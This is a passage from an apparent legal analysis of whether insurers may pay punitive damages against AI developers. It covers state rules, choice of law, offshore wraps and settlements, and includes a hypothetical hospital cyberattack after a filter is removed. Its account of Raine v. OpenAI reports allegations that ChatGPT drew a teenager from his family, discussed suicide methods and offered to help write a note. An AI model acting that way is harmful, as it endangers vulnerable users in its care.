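Benatuil's *Punitive damages* (2023), a guide by a broker at Willis Towers Watson, agrees with TransRe that at least 26 states allow insurance for a company's own misconduct. Porter counted about 23. Finsness, writing around 2020, found 11 states where punitive damages were plainly uninsurable and four that made an exception for vicarious liability, compared with 12 in the table above.

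Part of the disagreement is about how to classify states. Finsness puts California and Florida among her 11 uninsurable states, although courts in both allow insurance for punitive damages based on vicarious liability. Both states would therefore count as insurable for an employer held liable for a rogue employee's conduct, but not for a company held liable for its board's decision.

The legal authority for listing a state as not allowing insurance for punitive damages can also be thin. Goldwater and Shorris base their entries for Maine and Massachusetts mainly on cases about uninsured or underinsured drivers. In these cases, the victim's own insurer pays because the driver at fault has too little insurance or none. Making that insurer pay punitive damages would punish a company with no connection to the wrongdoer. A court can reasonably refuse to do that without deciding whether the wrongdoer's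 own insurer may pay.

The main authorities for Minnesota and Ohio are federal courts' interpretations of state law, which the states' supreme courts can reject. Missouri could go in more than one group because one court there refused coverage under a motorist's policy and another allowed it under a policy for police officers.

States also use the term "punitive damages" for different things. Connecticut limits them to the plaintiff's litigation costs, so they partly serve as compensation, and some courts have suggested that this could make them insurable. Alabama law treats all damages for wrongful death as punitive, even if the defendant was merely negligent. Alabama allows insurance for punitive damages. If it didn't, the hospital patients' families could win a wrongful-death case there and collect nothing from the developer's insurers. Wisdom expressly left wrongful-death damages of this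 kind out of his ruling.

Some entries are probably wrong. Porter lists West Virginia among three states that appear to prohibit cover entirely, but Goldwater and Shorris cite *Hensley v. Erie Insurance Co.* (1981), which allowed it for gross, reckless or wanton negligence. TransRe cites no cases for its classifications, and it lists California's punitive damages as going to the state in its summary but to the plaintiff in its appendix. Porter warns that scholars reach different conclusions about the same state's law. A developer should look up the case behind any "yes" or "no" in these lists and check whether it concerned recklessness or intent.

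### Punishment for an employee's misconduct

Even the *McNulty* court accepted that an employer could insure against punitive damages for misconduct in which it took no part. Judge Wisdom cited a 1934 decision in which another federal appeals court allowed an insurer to pay because the employer had not intended the employee's act. The ban exists to make wrongdoers pay, and that reason doesn't apply to an innocent employer.

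How much this exception matters depends on when a state lets juries award punitive damages against an employer. California requires a senior person at the company to share the blame, so a company that owes punitive damages has usually done wrong itself, and the exception covers little. Florida similarly requires that the company took part in the misconduct, its managers consented to it, or the company was grossly negligent.

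In Pennsylvania and Oklahoma, according to Goldwater and Shorris, an employer can owe punitive damages for something an employee did in the course of the job, even if no manager approved it. Suppose an AI developer's engineer in Pittsburgh knows that a filter lets working attack code through, but ships it to a hospital supplier anyway to meet a deadline, without telling anyone senior. A Pennsylvania jury could punish the developer for the engineer's recklessness, and the developer's insurer could lawfully pay. If the chief executive had told the engineer to ship it, the developer would have to pay the damages itself.

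New York's highest court held in *Zurich Insurance Co. v. Shearson Lehman Hutton* (1994) that public policy bars insurance for punitive damages even if the insured company's liability is vicarious.

A jury that awards punitive damages against a company doesn't always explain whether it blamed the company itself or only the employee. In *Magnum Foods v. Continental Casualty* (1994), a federal appeals court applying Oklahoma law required the insurer to prove the basis of the award, so the insurer has to pay if the basis is unclear. Oklahoma insurers therefore have a strong reason to want detailed verdict forms, while the companies they insure may prefer vague ones.

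### The states most likely to matter to an AI developer

The table gives the rule and main authority for eleven states. Most of the authorities are decades old, so a newer ruling or statute could change an entry.

| State | Can an insurer pay punitive damages? | Main authority | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, except for vicarious liability | *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999) | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have their headquarters there |
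| Delaware | Yes | *Whalen v. On-Deck* (1986) | Many large US companies incorporate there |
| Florida | No, except for vicarious liability | *U.S. Concrete Pipe v. Bould* (1983) | A Florida jury punished Tesla in 2025 |
| Illinois | No, except for vicarious liability | *Beaver v. Country Mutual* (1981) | The ruling came from an intermediate court |
| Nevada | Yes, unless the policyholder intended injury | Nevada Revised Statutes, section 681A.095 | Conscious disregard remains insurable |
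| New Jersey | No, except for vicarious liability | *Johnson & Johnson v. Aetna* (1995) | The ruling came from an intermediate court |
| New York | No, even for vicarious liability | *Home Insurance v. American Home Products* (1990); *Zurich v. Shearson* (1994) | The ban extends to awards made in other states |
| Pennsylvania | No, except for vicarious liability | *Butterfield v. Giuntoli* (1995) | Juries can punish an employer whose managers did nothing wrong |
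| Texas | Yes in at least some cases of gross negligence | *Fairfield v. Stephens Martin Paving* (2008) | The rule outside workplace injuries is uncertain |
| Utah | No | Utah Code, section 31A-20-101 | The statute forbids insurers even to attempt it |
| Washington | Generally awards none, but allows insurance for awards made elsewhere | Goldwater and Shorris, who cite no case | Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters there |

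California's ban on insuring punitive damages goes further than section 533, because it applies even if the jury found only conscious disregard.

Texas is harder to predict. Horvitz & Levy's *Texas Supreme Court Holds That Punitive Damages Against Employer Are Insurable* (2008) reports that the court, answering a question from a federal appeals court, held that public policy does not prevent an insurer from paying punitive damages for an employer's gross negligence. That should help a developer whose executive read the warning and approved the release, since a Texas court might well class that decision as gross negligence. But the case concerned a worker's death and an employer's insurance, and Porter notes that the court thought a ban on coverage might be appropriate in "extreme circumstances". Knowingly removing a safeguard before a mass-casualty attack could easily qualify.

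A dispute can involve several of these states. Wisdom held that Virginia law governed Smith's insurance contract, but he looked to Florida law to decide what the punitive damages were for. A developer might be headquartered in California, incorporated in Delaware and face trial in Texas. Texas's rule on insuring punitive damages wouldn't necessarily apply just because a Texas jury awarded them. If New York law governed the policy, the insurer couldn't pay the award even if every other state involved allowed it.

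### Two verdicts against technology companies

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta was responsible for 70% of each sum ($2.1 million) and YouTube for the other 30% ($900,000).

Under California law, an insurer could pay no more than the compensation, which is half of what each company owes. If the jury punished the companies for conscious disregard of users' safety, section 533 shouldn't stop an insurer from paying that half. But if an insurer proved in a separate case that a company knew the harm was practically certain, the insurer could not lawfully pay any of what that company owes.

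Either company may still lack a policy that covers the compensation. In an initial ruling, Judge Rennie decided against Meta in its dispute with its general liability insurers because designing the platforms was not an accident. Other kinds of policy might cover the compensation.

The sums are trivial for companies of this size, but about 3,400 complaints over individual children were pending when Judge Rennie ruled. If each ended in the same award, which is very unlikely, the punitive damages alone would exceed $10 billion, and none of that would be insurable under California's rule.

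The Florida verdict, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, was much larger. In 2019 a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system sped through an intersection in the Florida Keys after its driver dropped his phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami valued their losses at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of that, or about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

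If Florida's rule applied, its exception for vicarious liability would not help Tesla, because the jury punished the company for its own conduct. An insurer could lawfully pay the $43 million in compensatory damages but none of the $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla would bear more than 80% of the judgment whatever insurance it had bought.

Another state's law might produce a different answer. When the crash happened, Tesla had its headquarters in California and was incorporated in Delaware. It has since moved both to Texas. California law would forbid an insurer to pay the punitive damages, while Delaware law would allow it if Tesla had a policy covering them.

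If another company owed the same $243 million and had $100 million of insurance that covered punitive damages, its insurers would pay the full $100 million under Delaware law but only $43 million under Florida law.

The difference between states disappears in a large enough catastrophe, because compensation alone would exhaust the insurance. If a developer with $300 million of insurance owed $2 billion in compensation and $2 billion in punitive damages, its insurers would pay $300 million in Delaware, Florida or anywhere else that allowed them to pay the compensation. State rules on punitive damages matter most in cases like Tesla's, where the punitive damages are large but the compensation would leave part of a big company's insurance unspent.

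## How companies get punitive damages paid despite the bans

California law forbids insurers to pay punitive damages that a jury awards against a developer for its executives' own decisions. To get around such a ban, companies can try to have a more permissive state's law govern the policy, buy a second policy offshore, or settle before the verdict.

### Which state's law governs the policy

Suppose the developer is incorporated in Delaware, runs its business from California and loses the hospital families' lawsuit in Texas. Its policy doesn't name a governing law. Delaware lets insurers pay punitive damages, California doesn't, and the Texas rule is uncertain.

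The court that hears the insurance dispute decides which state's law applies, and it need not be the court that tried the families' case. It usually checks first whether the states' laws would lead to different results, because otherwise there is no conflict to resolve. In *Continental Cas. Co. v. Fibreboard Corp.* (1991), for example, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California began by comparing California's ban with the law of West Virginia and Texas. If the laws conflict, a court applies its own state's method for choosing between them.

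Delaware courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the insurance contract. In a dispute over the chemical company Chemtura's nationwide insurance program, a lower court had applied the law of whichever state each claim came from. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this in 2017 because the same policy wording would then mean different things depending on which facility a claim involved. A New Jersey appeals court reasoned similarly in December 2025. According to Simpson Thacher's *Insurance Law Alert* (2026), it applied New York law to a coverage dispute over a punch thrown in a New Jersey casino, because the insurer had issued the policy in New York to people who lived there. So these courts probably wouldn't apply Texas law to a policy just because the verdict came from Texas.

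In the Dole Food case (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court applied Delaware law even though the parties had negotiated the policy in California. Salzman and Tomas, in an article on an insurer's website, call it a "disturbing trend" that Delaware courts apply their own law almost by default to companies incorporated there. But Dole's policy was directors and officers (D&O) insurance, and a general liability insurer could argue that a developer's state of incorporation has much less to do with hospital deaths than with D&O claims.

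California courts interpret a contract under the law of the place where the parties are to perform it. Pasich LLP's *Appellate Ruling Shows the Importance of Choice of Law for Insurance* describes how the manufacturer Textron used this rule. Textron had argued in 1987 that Rhode Island law governed its insurance policies. When it was later sued in California over asbestos, it argued for California law because its insurer would have to defend it there. An AI developer on trial in Texas could make the same argument for Texas law. But the rule is about what a policy means, and a California judge may be much less willing to apply another state's law on whether insurers can pay punitive damages.

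The outcome can therefore depend on who sues first and where, and insurers can move quickly. In the California Court of Appeal case *Stonewall Surplus Lines Ins. Co. v. Johnson Controls, Inc.* (1993), three insurers went to court shortly after a jury awarded $6.5 million in punitive damages against the company they insured.

### Clauses that choose the most favorable law

A company can try to settle the question in advance with a "most favorable jurisdiction" clause. The insurer Prudential had one in its own $50 million professional liability policy from Chubb, and the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Chubb Custom Insurance Company v. The Prudential Insurance Company of America* (2008) quotes it. In any dispute over whether the damages are insurable, the clause applies the law "most favorable to the insurability of those damages". The parties can choose only among places with a connection to the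 case:

- where a court awarded the damages
- where the wrongful act occurred
- where the policyholder is incorporated or has its principal place of business
- where the insurer is incorporated or has its principal place of business

The developer's most-favorable clause would point to Delaware, but it would help only with the public-policy bar, not with the accident requirement or the exclusions. The policy must also cover punitive damages, or at least not exclude them, as Swiss Re's *Navigate the maze of punitive damages insurance options* points out. Some D&O policies cover them only "where insurable by law", and a most-favorable clause then determines which law applies.

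The broker Newfront's *Navigating Punitive Damages* describes these clauses as untested. Two cases have come close to testing one.

The first was Prudential's. After an Ohio court ordered a Prudential subsidiary to pay compensatory and punitive damages for moving customers' retirement money without permission, the insurers refused to pay and sued in New Jersey in September 2004. Prudential sued in Delaware almost a year later. It argued that the New Jersey courts should defer to Delaware's because the policy required the insurers to submit to any US court Prudential chose. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that this promise didn't stop an insurer from suing first. Prudential also feared that New Jersey courts would ignore the most-favorable clause. The court replied that whichever court hears the case is "bound generally to follow" the clause, and in a footnote it doubted that New Jersey's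 public policy would prevent this. But the insurers had already conceded that Delaware law applied, so nobody was asking the court to strike the clause down.

In the second case, a Delaware court did enforce a clause of this kind. The bankruptcy estate of the shoe company Nine West had accused the investment firm Sycamore Partners of leaving it with too much debt, and Sycamore settled for $120 million (Morris James' *Superior Court Applies Law Most Favorable Choice*). The insurers called the payment a return of ill-gotten gains, which they said New York law forbade them to cover. They argued for New York law because Sycamore was based and had negotiated its policies in New York. The D&O Diary's *Delaware Court Rejects D&O Insurers' Uninsurability Defense* (2021) reports that Judge Abigail LeGrow held that the clause "unambiguously" let Sycamore choose which law applied, and Delaware law allowed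 the cover. This is the best precedent for policyholders, but it concerned restitution rather than punitive damages, and a Delaware judge was applying Delaware law.

The clause would be harder to enforce in a state that bans the cover. Porter and Jones, in *Punitive Damages in Employment Practices Liability Insurance*, think it should fail there because enforcing it would make the ban ineffective. They work for Chubb Bermuda, which sells a competing product, but their argument is good. According to Swiss Re, some state regulators permit only restrictive versions of the clause.

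Courts generally apply the law that an insurance policy names. Hinshaw's *Insurance Policy Choice of Law Provision Again Faces Public Policy Challenge* notes exceptions based on public policy and describes a dispute over whether California had a "materially greater interest" than New York, whose law the policy named. California's interest would be clear if a California company's executives had relaxed the filter at its office there.

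A later New Jersey ruling against Johnson & Johnson also suggests that companies shouldn't rely on the *Chubb* footnote. A Missouri jury had found that the company's talc products caused ovarian cancer and awarded 22 plaintiffs $550 million in compensation and $4.14 billion in punitive damages. An appeals court cut the punitive damages to about $1.6 billion. In *Atlanta International Insurance Company v. Johnson & Johnson* (2025), Judge Gary Wolinetz of the Superior Court of New Jersey followed an earlier appeals court decision against the company and held that the footnote had not changed the state's ban on insuring punitive damages. Johnson & Johnson asked him to reconsider, according to Mealey's *J&J Wants 2nd Look At Ruling Nixing Insurance After $4.69B Talc Verdict* (2025).

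A developer is better off negotiating for a favorable court as well as a favorable law. Simpson Thacher's *New York Court Holds That Policy's Choice of Law Clause Is Not* (2026) describes a Texas property owner that sued its insurer in Texas. The policy required the parties to litigate in New York, so the case moved there, and a federal judge upheld the policy's choice of New York law despite a Texas insurance statute. The choice of New York law favored the insurer, but a developer with enough bargaining power could ask for a policy that specifies Delaware courts and Delaware law.

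### Punitive wraps

A punitive wrap is a separate policy that a company buys outside the United States. Swiss Re traces wraps to the mid-1980s, when Bermuda insurers that US state regulators did not supervise began selling them to cover punitive damages that state bans left uninsured. Bermuda insurers still issue most wraps.

The developer keeps its ordinary US policy and buys a wrap alongside it. If a jury awards both kinds of damages, the US insurer pays the compensation but refuses to pay the punitive part because state law forbids insuring it. The wrap then covers the punitive part. According to Porter and Jones, a wrap pays only after a final judgment at trial, and only if the US policy covers the underlying loss. It generally doesn't pay for lawyers.

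The two policies share one limit, so whatever the US insurer pays in compensation reduces what the wrap can pay. Suppose a company owes $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, as Tesla did in Florida, and has a $100 million policy with a matching wrap. The US insurer pays $43 million, the wrap pays the remaining $57 million, and the company pays $143 million itself. It would pay the same amount with a single $100 million policy in a state that allows cover for punitive damages.

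Newfront puts the price of a wrap at 10–15% of the wrapped layer, presumably meaning the layer's premium. If the developer paid $2 million a year for the US policy, the wrap would add $200,000 to $300,000. The shared limit probably helps keep the price down, since the wrap never raises the maximum insurers might have to pay.

State regulators control insurers mainly by licensing them and reviewing their policy forms. They therefore have little power over a company like Chubb Bermuda, which has no US license and sells only through brokers outside the United States. A regulator could still pursue a broker who arranged the purchase from an office in San Francisco, which is one reason to do all the business offshore.

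A US judge could refuse to enforce a wrap, but the dispute may never reach a US court, because Bermuda liability policies commonly require private arbitration, often in London. An insurer that wants to keep selling wraps also has a good commercial reason to pay. Porter and Jones say that wraps provide "certainty of coverage", but this is a seller's claim. A developer whose wrap insurer refused to pay might have to arbitrate abroad, with little prospect of help from a court at home. Swiss Re also advises buyers to consider how the purchase might affect their reputation, since an AI developer could have to explain to a jury or a Senate committee why it had insured itself against punishment.

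The more serious weakness is that the wrap depends on the US policy. Judge Wolinetz held that Johnson & Johnson had no cover even for the compensation. The Missouri courts had found that the company knew of the asbestos danger and recklessly disregarded its customers' safety. He took such reprehensible conduct to show that the company expected or intended the cancers, so there was no "occurrence". A wrap of the kind Porter and Jones describe would have paid nothing after that ruling. A developer's wrap would also pay nothing if a court decided, as in Meta's case, that the developer's design choices were not an accident.

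Wraps also do little in a very large catastrophe, because compensation alone would use up the shared limit. Insurers generally write them to reimburse the policyholder, so a developer without the cash to pay the award first may struggle to collect.

### Settling before a verdict

A settlement usually ends every claim in a lawsuit for one sum. Because no jury has awarded punitive damages, and the agreement rarely says that any of the money is for punishment, the insurer can treat the payment as compensation. Suppose families suing an AI developer might win $60 million in compensation and another $60 million in punitive damages at trial, but settle for $70 million. If the policy limit is high enough, the insurer may pay all of it, including whatever the families received for giving up their claim to punitive damages.

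This doesn't work if the company settles the punitive claim separately. In the early 1980s a Missouri jury awarded $517,500 in punitive damages against Johnson & Johnson. An appeals court reversed the award, and the company then settled the punitive claim for $355,237. New Jersey's courts refused to make Johnson & Johnson's insurer reimburse the settlement, because the payment was plainly for the punitive claim.

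California law is unclear on how much an insurer may contribute to a settlement that includes a punitive claim. A California appeals court wrote in *J.B. Aguerre v. American Guarantee* (1997) that an insurer should pay only what it thinks the compensatory claims are worth, because the ban on insuring punitive damages applies to settlements too. The insurer must cooperate if the company wants to add its own money to settle the punitive claim. Nobody can say exactly what a jury would award for a patient's death, so an insurer that wants to settle can justify a wide range of figures, while one that doesn't can cite *Aguerre* as a reason not to pay more than its own estimate of the compensatory claims.

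But California law requires an insurer to accept a reasonable settlement offer within the policy limit. If it wrongly refuses, it can owe the company the full compensatory judgment, even the part above the limit. According to Plaintiff Magazine's *You want the insurance company to pay how much*, an offer is reasonable if *covered* damages are reasonably likely to exceed the limit. Punitive damages aren't covered, so the California Supreme Court had to decide who pays them when an insurer wrongly refuses to settle.

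### PPG v. Transamerica

The case began in Colorado in 1982, when another vehicle hit George Miller's truck, which jumped a curb and struck a light pole. The windshield popped out, and Miller was thrown through the opening and left quadriplegic. Solaglas had installed the windshield with silicone, although the truck maker's manual and industry safety standards called for urethane.

Solaglas won the first trial, but an appeals court ordered another. Miller then offered to settle for an amount within the $1.5 million limit of Solaglas's primary policy with Transamerica. Solaglas asked Transamerica to accept, but the insurer refused. At the second trial, the jury awarded $5.1 million in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages. Transamerica paid its $1.5 million plus almost $1.3 million in costs and interest, and a second insurer paid the remaining $3.6 million in compensation. PPG Industries,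 which had acquired Solaglas, paid the punitive damages and sued Transamerica to recover the $1 million.

The California Supreme Court's *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Transamerica Ins. Co.* (1999) ruled for the insurer by four votes to three. The majority assumed that a settlement would have spared PPG the punitive award. But it held that public policy prevented PPG from treating Transamerica as legally responsible for the award, and gave three reasons:

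- An insurer's negligence shouldn't reduce a company's liability for its own intentional wrongdoing.
- Passing punitive damages to an insurer would stop them from punishing and deterring, as Judge Wisdom had argued in *McNulty*.
- Making Transamerica cover the loss would amount to insuring punitive damages, which California forbids.

Justice Stanley Mosk answered each point in his dissent. He wrote that the rule about negligence and intentional wrongs compares the parties to one lawsuit, while PPG was suing over a separate wrong by Transamerica. He thought it "inconceivable" that a company would misbehave in the hope that its insurer would later mishandle a settlement. He also argued that Transamerica would be paying damages for its own misconduct, not a benefit under the policy.

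Mosk has the better argument on deterrence. No executive would relax a safety filter because the insurer might turn down a good settlement offer. The majority also had to admit that a settlement would have let Solaglas escape punishment, and it accepted that result so that victims could be paid quickly. The majority's third reason is stronger, since an insurer would have ended up paying PPG's punitive damages, whatever the payment was called.

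The dissent also warned that insurers would gamble with their customers' money. Suppose the developer has a $50 million policy and the families offer to settle for $30 million. At trial, they would probably win $20 million in compensation, which the insurer would pay, and $60 million in punitive damages, which it wouldn't. The insurer expects to save $10 million by going to trial, while the developer risks $60 million that it can't recover from anyone. The developer's best option is to add $10 million of its own to the insurer's $20 million and settle. *New Math* (Schlichter and Fountain 1999) observed that plaintiffs could no longer use the threat of punitive damages to pressure the insurer into settling. An insurer could still owe punitive damages for its own malice, oppression or fraud.

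When an insurer refuses to settle, the company sometimes agrees to a large judgment and gives the victims its claim against the insurer in exchange for their promise to collect nothing from the company. The California Supreme Court's *Hamilton v. Maryland Cas. Co.* (2002) made such deals less useful by holding that the agreed figure isn't presumed to be what the insurer owes. An insurer that has consistently disputed cover can sometimes stay out of a settlement. Simpson Thacher's *New Jersey Supreme Court Confirms Capacity Exclusion Bars D&O Coverage* (2026) reports that one insurer did so when the settlement included claims its policy excluded.

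These problems matter less when compensatory damages alone could be many times the policy limit. An insurer facing $2 billion in compensatory claims under a $300 million policy has a strong reason to accept an offer to settle for the limit, unless it has a good argument that the policy doesn't cover the deaths at all.

### Pleading to reach the insurance

Plaintiffs' lawyers want the insurer to have that reason to settle, so they usually allege negligence even when the facts suggest something worse. They can also allege deliberate wrongdoing in the same complaint, as the talc plaintiffs did when they accused Johnson & Johnson of "negligent, willful, and wrongful conduct."

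Courts can disregard a claim's negligence label, as Meta found. Simpson Thacher reports that in *Primary Arms*, the court dismissed the negligence claims as "conclusory legal labels" that didn't fit the facts alleged.

The threat of punitive damages is still useful in negotiations, because it frightens the developer into contributing its own money. Carrying out the threat is riskier, because a court may later rule that the insurer owes nothing. Judge Wolinetz ruled that way for Travelers after the Missouri judgment against Johnson & Johnson, but the victims lost nothing because the company could afford to pay them itself. If a developer couldn't pay its victims in full, a similar ruling would deprive them of insurance money for their compensation, so their lawyers might do better to settle before a jury decides what the executives knew.

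## A worked case: a developer weakens its safety framework and a catastrophe follows

Lawyers usually have to reconstruct what executives knew from emails and testimony. With AI developers, they can start from the published safety frameworks, which the leading companies have revised several times since the start of 2025. Some revisions tightened the rules, but a lawsuit after a catastrophe would probably begin with those that loosened them.

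### How developers have loosened their frameworks

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs how it tests for dangerous capabilities. The new version allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also removed persuasion, such as political manipulation by a model, from the risks tracked under the framework, and said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations.

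The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was similarly conditional. The company explained that some precautions do society little good unless every leading developer takes them, so whether it adopted them might depend on what the others did. The next version, in September, extended the framework to models that manipulate people or interfere with attempts to shut them down, so Google's record is mixed.

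Anthropic made the largest change. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop training or releasing more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to do this unilaterally. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry, and adds regular public reports on risk. The company argued that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would take the lead, which could make the world less safe.

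None of these revisions makes a company liable by itself, but the reasons for a revision could matter a good deal in an insurance dispute. A developer that drops a hacking filter because tests showed that it stopped few attacks has evidence that it thought the change would do little harm. If it drops the filter because rivals have none, it more or less admits that the danger remains, which jurors might hold against it when deciding on punitive damages. Still, the developer could answer that a criminal blocked by its model would have used another, and admitting a danger falls well short of admitting that harm was practically certain.

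### The record that SB 53 creates

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made this kind of explanation a legal duty. Companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

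Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the statute, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is far less than the damages from a catastrophe. The developer's published justification for changing its framework is likely to matter more, because victims could use it as evidence in their own lawsuit and insurers could use it to dispute coverage.

Suppose the developer writes that its filter was blocking thousands of legitimate security researchers, that account monitoring catches most attackers anyway, and that its testers measured only a small increase in risk. This would be good evidence that it didn't expect anyone to die. But it would also prove that the developer removed the filter on purpose and had considered cyberattacks. Under California's test for an accident, that may be enough to lose cover.

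A published justification that leaves out an internal warning could be worse for the developer than one that discloses it. If the families' lawyers later obtained a memo predicting attacks on hospitals, they could present the justification as a cover-up and add a claim for fraud. SB 53 lets developers redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years, so the lawyers could often demand it.

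The statute also makes it harder for senior people to remain unaware of a danger. A large developer must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report one, and must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in a report. A report should therefore reach the board within about three months, and after that the company could hardly argue that only an analyst had known.

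Because SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, turning off the filter while the framework still requires one breaks the law. An insurer whose policy excludes knowing violations then has a ready argument for denying coverage. If the developer first amends the framework and explains the change honestly, it has probably complied with SB 53, even if a jury later faults the decision.

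### Raine v. OpenAI

No court appears to have dealt with a catastrophe that followed a developer's weakening of its safety framework. The nearest real case concerns the death of one teenager and OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, which are separate from its safety framework.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In October their lawyers, Edelson PC, expanded the case with a *First Amended Complaint*, which alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, drew him away from his family, discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to help him write a note.

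The amended complaint centers on two rule changes. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the company replaced them with the Model Spec, which required ChatGPT to give distressed users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". On February 12, 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it instead in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The family alleges that OpenAI made both changes to keep users engaged.

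OpenAI has some room to dispute this account. The family's lawyers read the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote is narrower. They also acknowledge that in the 2025 version OpenAI still told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm. And a company might sincerely believe that a chatbot shouldn't abandon someone in distress.

The allegations about knowledge are stronger. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, yet no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents. The lawyers also allege that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, and that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch ahead of Google. They accuse OpenAI of treating the Preparedness Framework as an afterthought. They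 also cite OpenAI's later tests of GPT-4o on self-harm instructions, in which its score fell from 100% on single questions to 73.5% in longer conversations.

*News Alert* (2025), a press notice about the amended complaint, announced that the new evidence moved the case from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". It also reports that Adam's chats rose from a few dozen a day in January 2025 to about 300 a day in April, and that the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. These figures fit the family's theory, but they can't show that the February change caused the increase, because Adam's condition may have been getting worse for other reasons.

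The complaint is worded more carefully than the press notice. Its seven claims are for defective design and failure to warn (each under both strict liability and negligence), unfair competition, wrongful death, and a survival action on Adam's behalf. None is an intentional tort. The family seeks punitive damages through the survival action, and the complaint bases its allegation of malice on "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users.

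That wording matters for insurance because, under section 533, the compensation would be insurable after a finding of conscious disregard but not after a finding of intent. The lawyers avoided the allegation that would most clearly rule out an insurance payment, though they may not have been thinking about insurers.

They did much less to help OpenAI satisfy the accident requirement. The complaint calls Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", not a glitch, which strongly supports an insurer's argument that it wasn't an accident. Judge Rennie excused Meta's insurers from defending it against very similar allegations. Whether OpenAI's insurers are paying for its defense doesn't appear to be public.

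OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT caused the death and said the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). TechSpot reported that the company also blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT and argued that he had broken its terms of service. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT in just the way OpenAI programmed it to act. OpenAI responded in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. It had given the court the transcripts under seal.

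If a court accepted that Adam's use was unforeseeable, OpenAI would have an answer to the negligence claims and could tell its insurers that the death was an accident. But that argument is difficult for OpenAI to make because its own rules covered conversations about suicide in some detail.

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the Raines' lawsuit coordinated with 12 others against OpenAI, over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). The proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1 and is now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). It does not appear to have a trial date yet.

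One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would defeat the strict product-liability claims. But a general liability insurer might then argue that a faulty service belongs under OpenAI's tech E&O policy. Such policies often exclude bodily injury, so both insurers could deny coverage.

Public authorities have sued as well. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued in June 2026 and eight states followed in October. The eight states want financial penalties, which insurers often can't or won't pay. They also want a court order against developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models share human values. Liability insurance pays damages, so it generally wouldn't replace revenue a developer lost by obeying such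 an order.

### Who pays a $4 billion judgment

This case returns to the developer with the hacking filter, but the harm is much larger. The developer is a Delaware corporation headquartered in San Francisco, and its safety framework requires the filter on its most capable model. The head of safety research warns the chief executive in a memo that without the filter, criminals could use the model to shut down hospitals. The chief executive reads the memo, deletes the requirement from the framework and has the filter switched off. Seven months later, a gang uses the model to attack dozens of hospitals.

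The victims and their families bring their claims together in California and can prove $2 billion in compensatory damages. If the jury awards punitive damages, they will add another $2 billion. The developer has $500 million of general liability insurance, and the insurers pay defense costs on top of that limit. The policy has the usual exclusion for expected or intended harm but no AI exclusion, and California law governs it. The developer can raise at most $3 billion of its own money.

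**The insurers refuse to defend.** They go to court early, as Meta's insurers did, and argue that the families allege a deliberate decision. The memo supports their argument. The developer made no accidental slip comparable to a misprint or a dropped chainsaw, and it can't easily call the attack unforeseen when its own head of safety research had foreseen it. If the judge agrees with the insurers, they pay nothing for the developer's lawyers and almost certainly nothing toward the judgment. The developer then owes $2 billion if the jury finds only negligence and $4 billion if it adds punitive damages. The developer has only $3 billion, so $1 billion of the larger judgment would go unpaid.

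A San Francisco developer should probably plan for this outcome, at least until the appeal in Meta's case is over. In the cases below, the developer has instead persuaded a court that the attack was an accident.

**The jury finds negligence.** The jurors believe that the chief executive carelessly but honestly expected the remaining safeguards to stop an attack, and they award no punitive damages. Neither the exclusion nor section 533 applies, so the insurers pay their full $500 million, the developer pays the remaining $1.5 billion, and the families collect the entire award.

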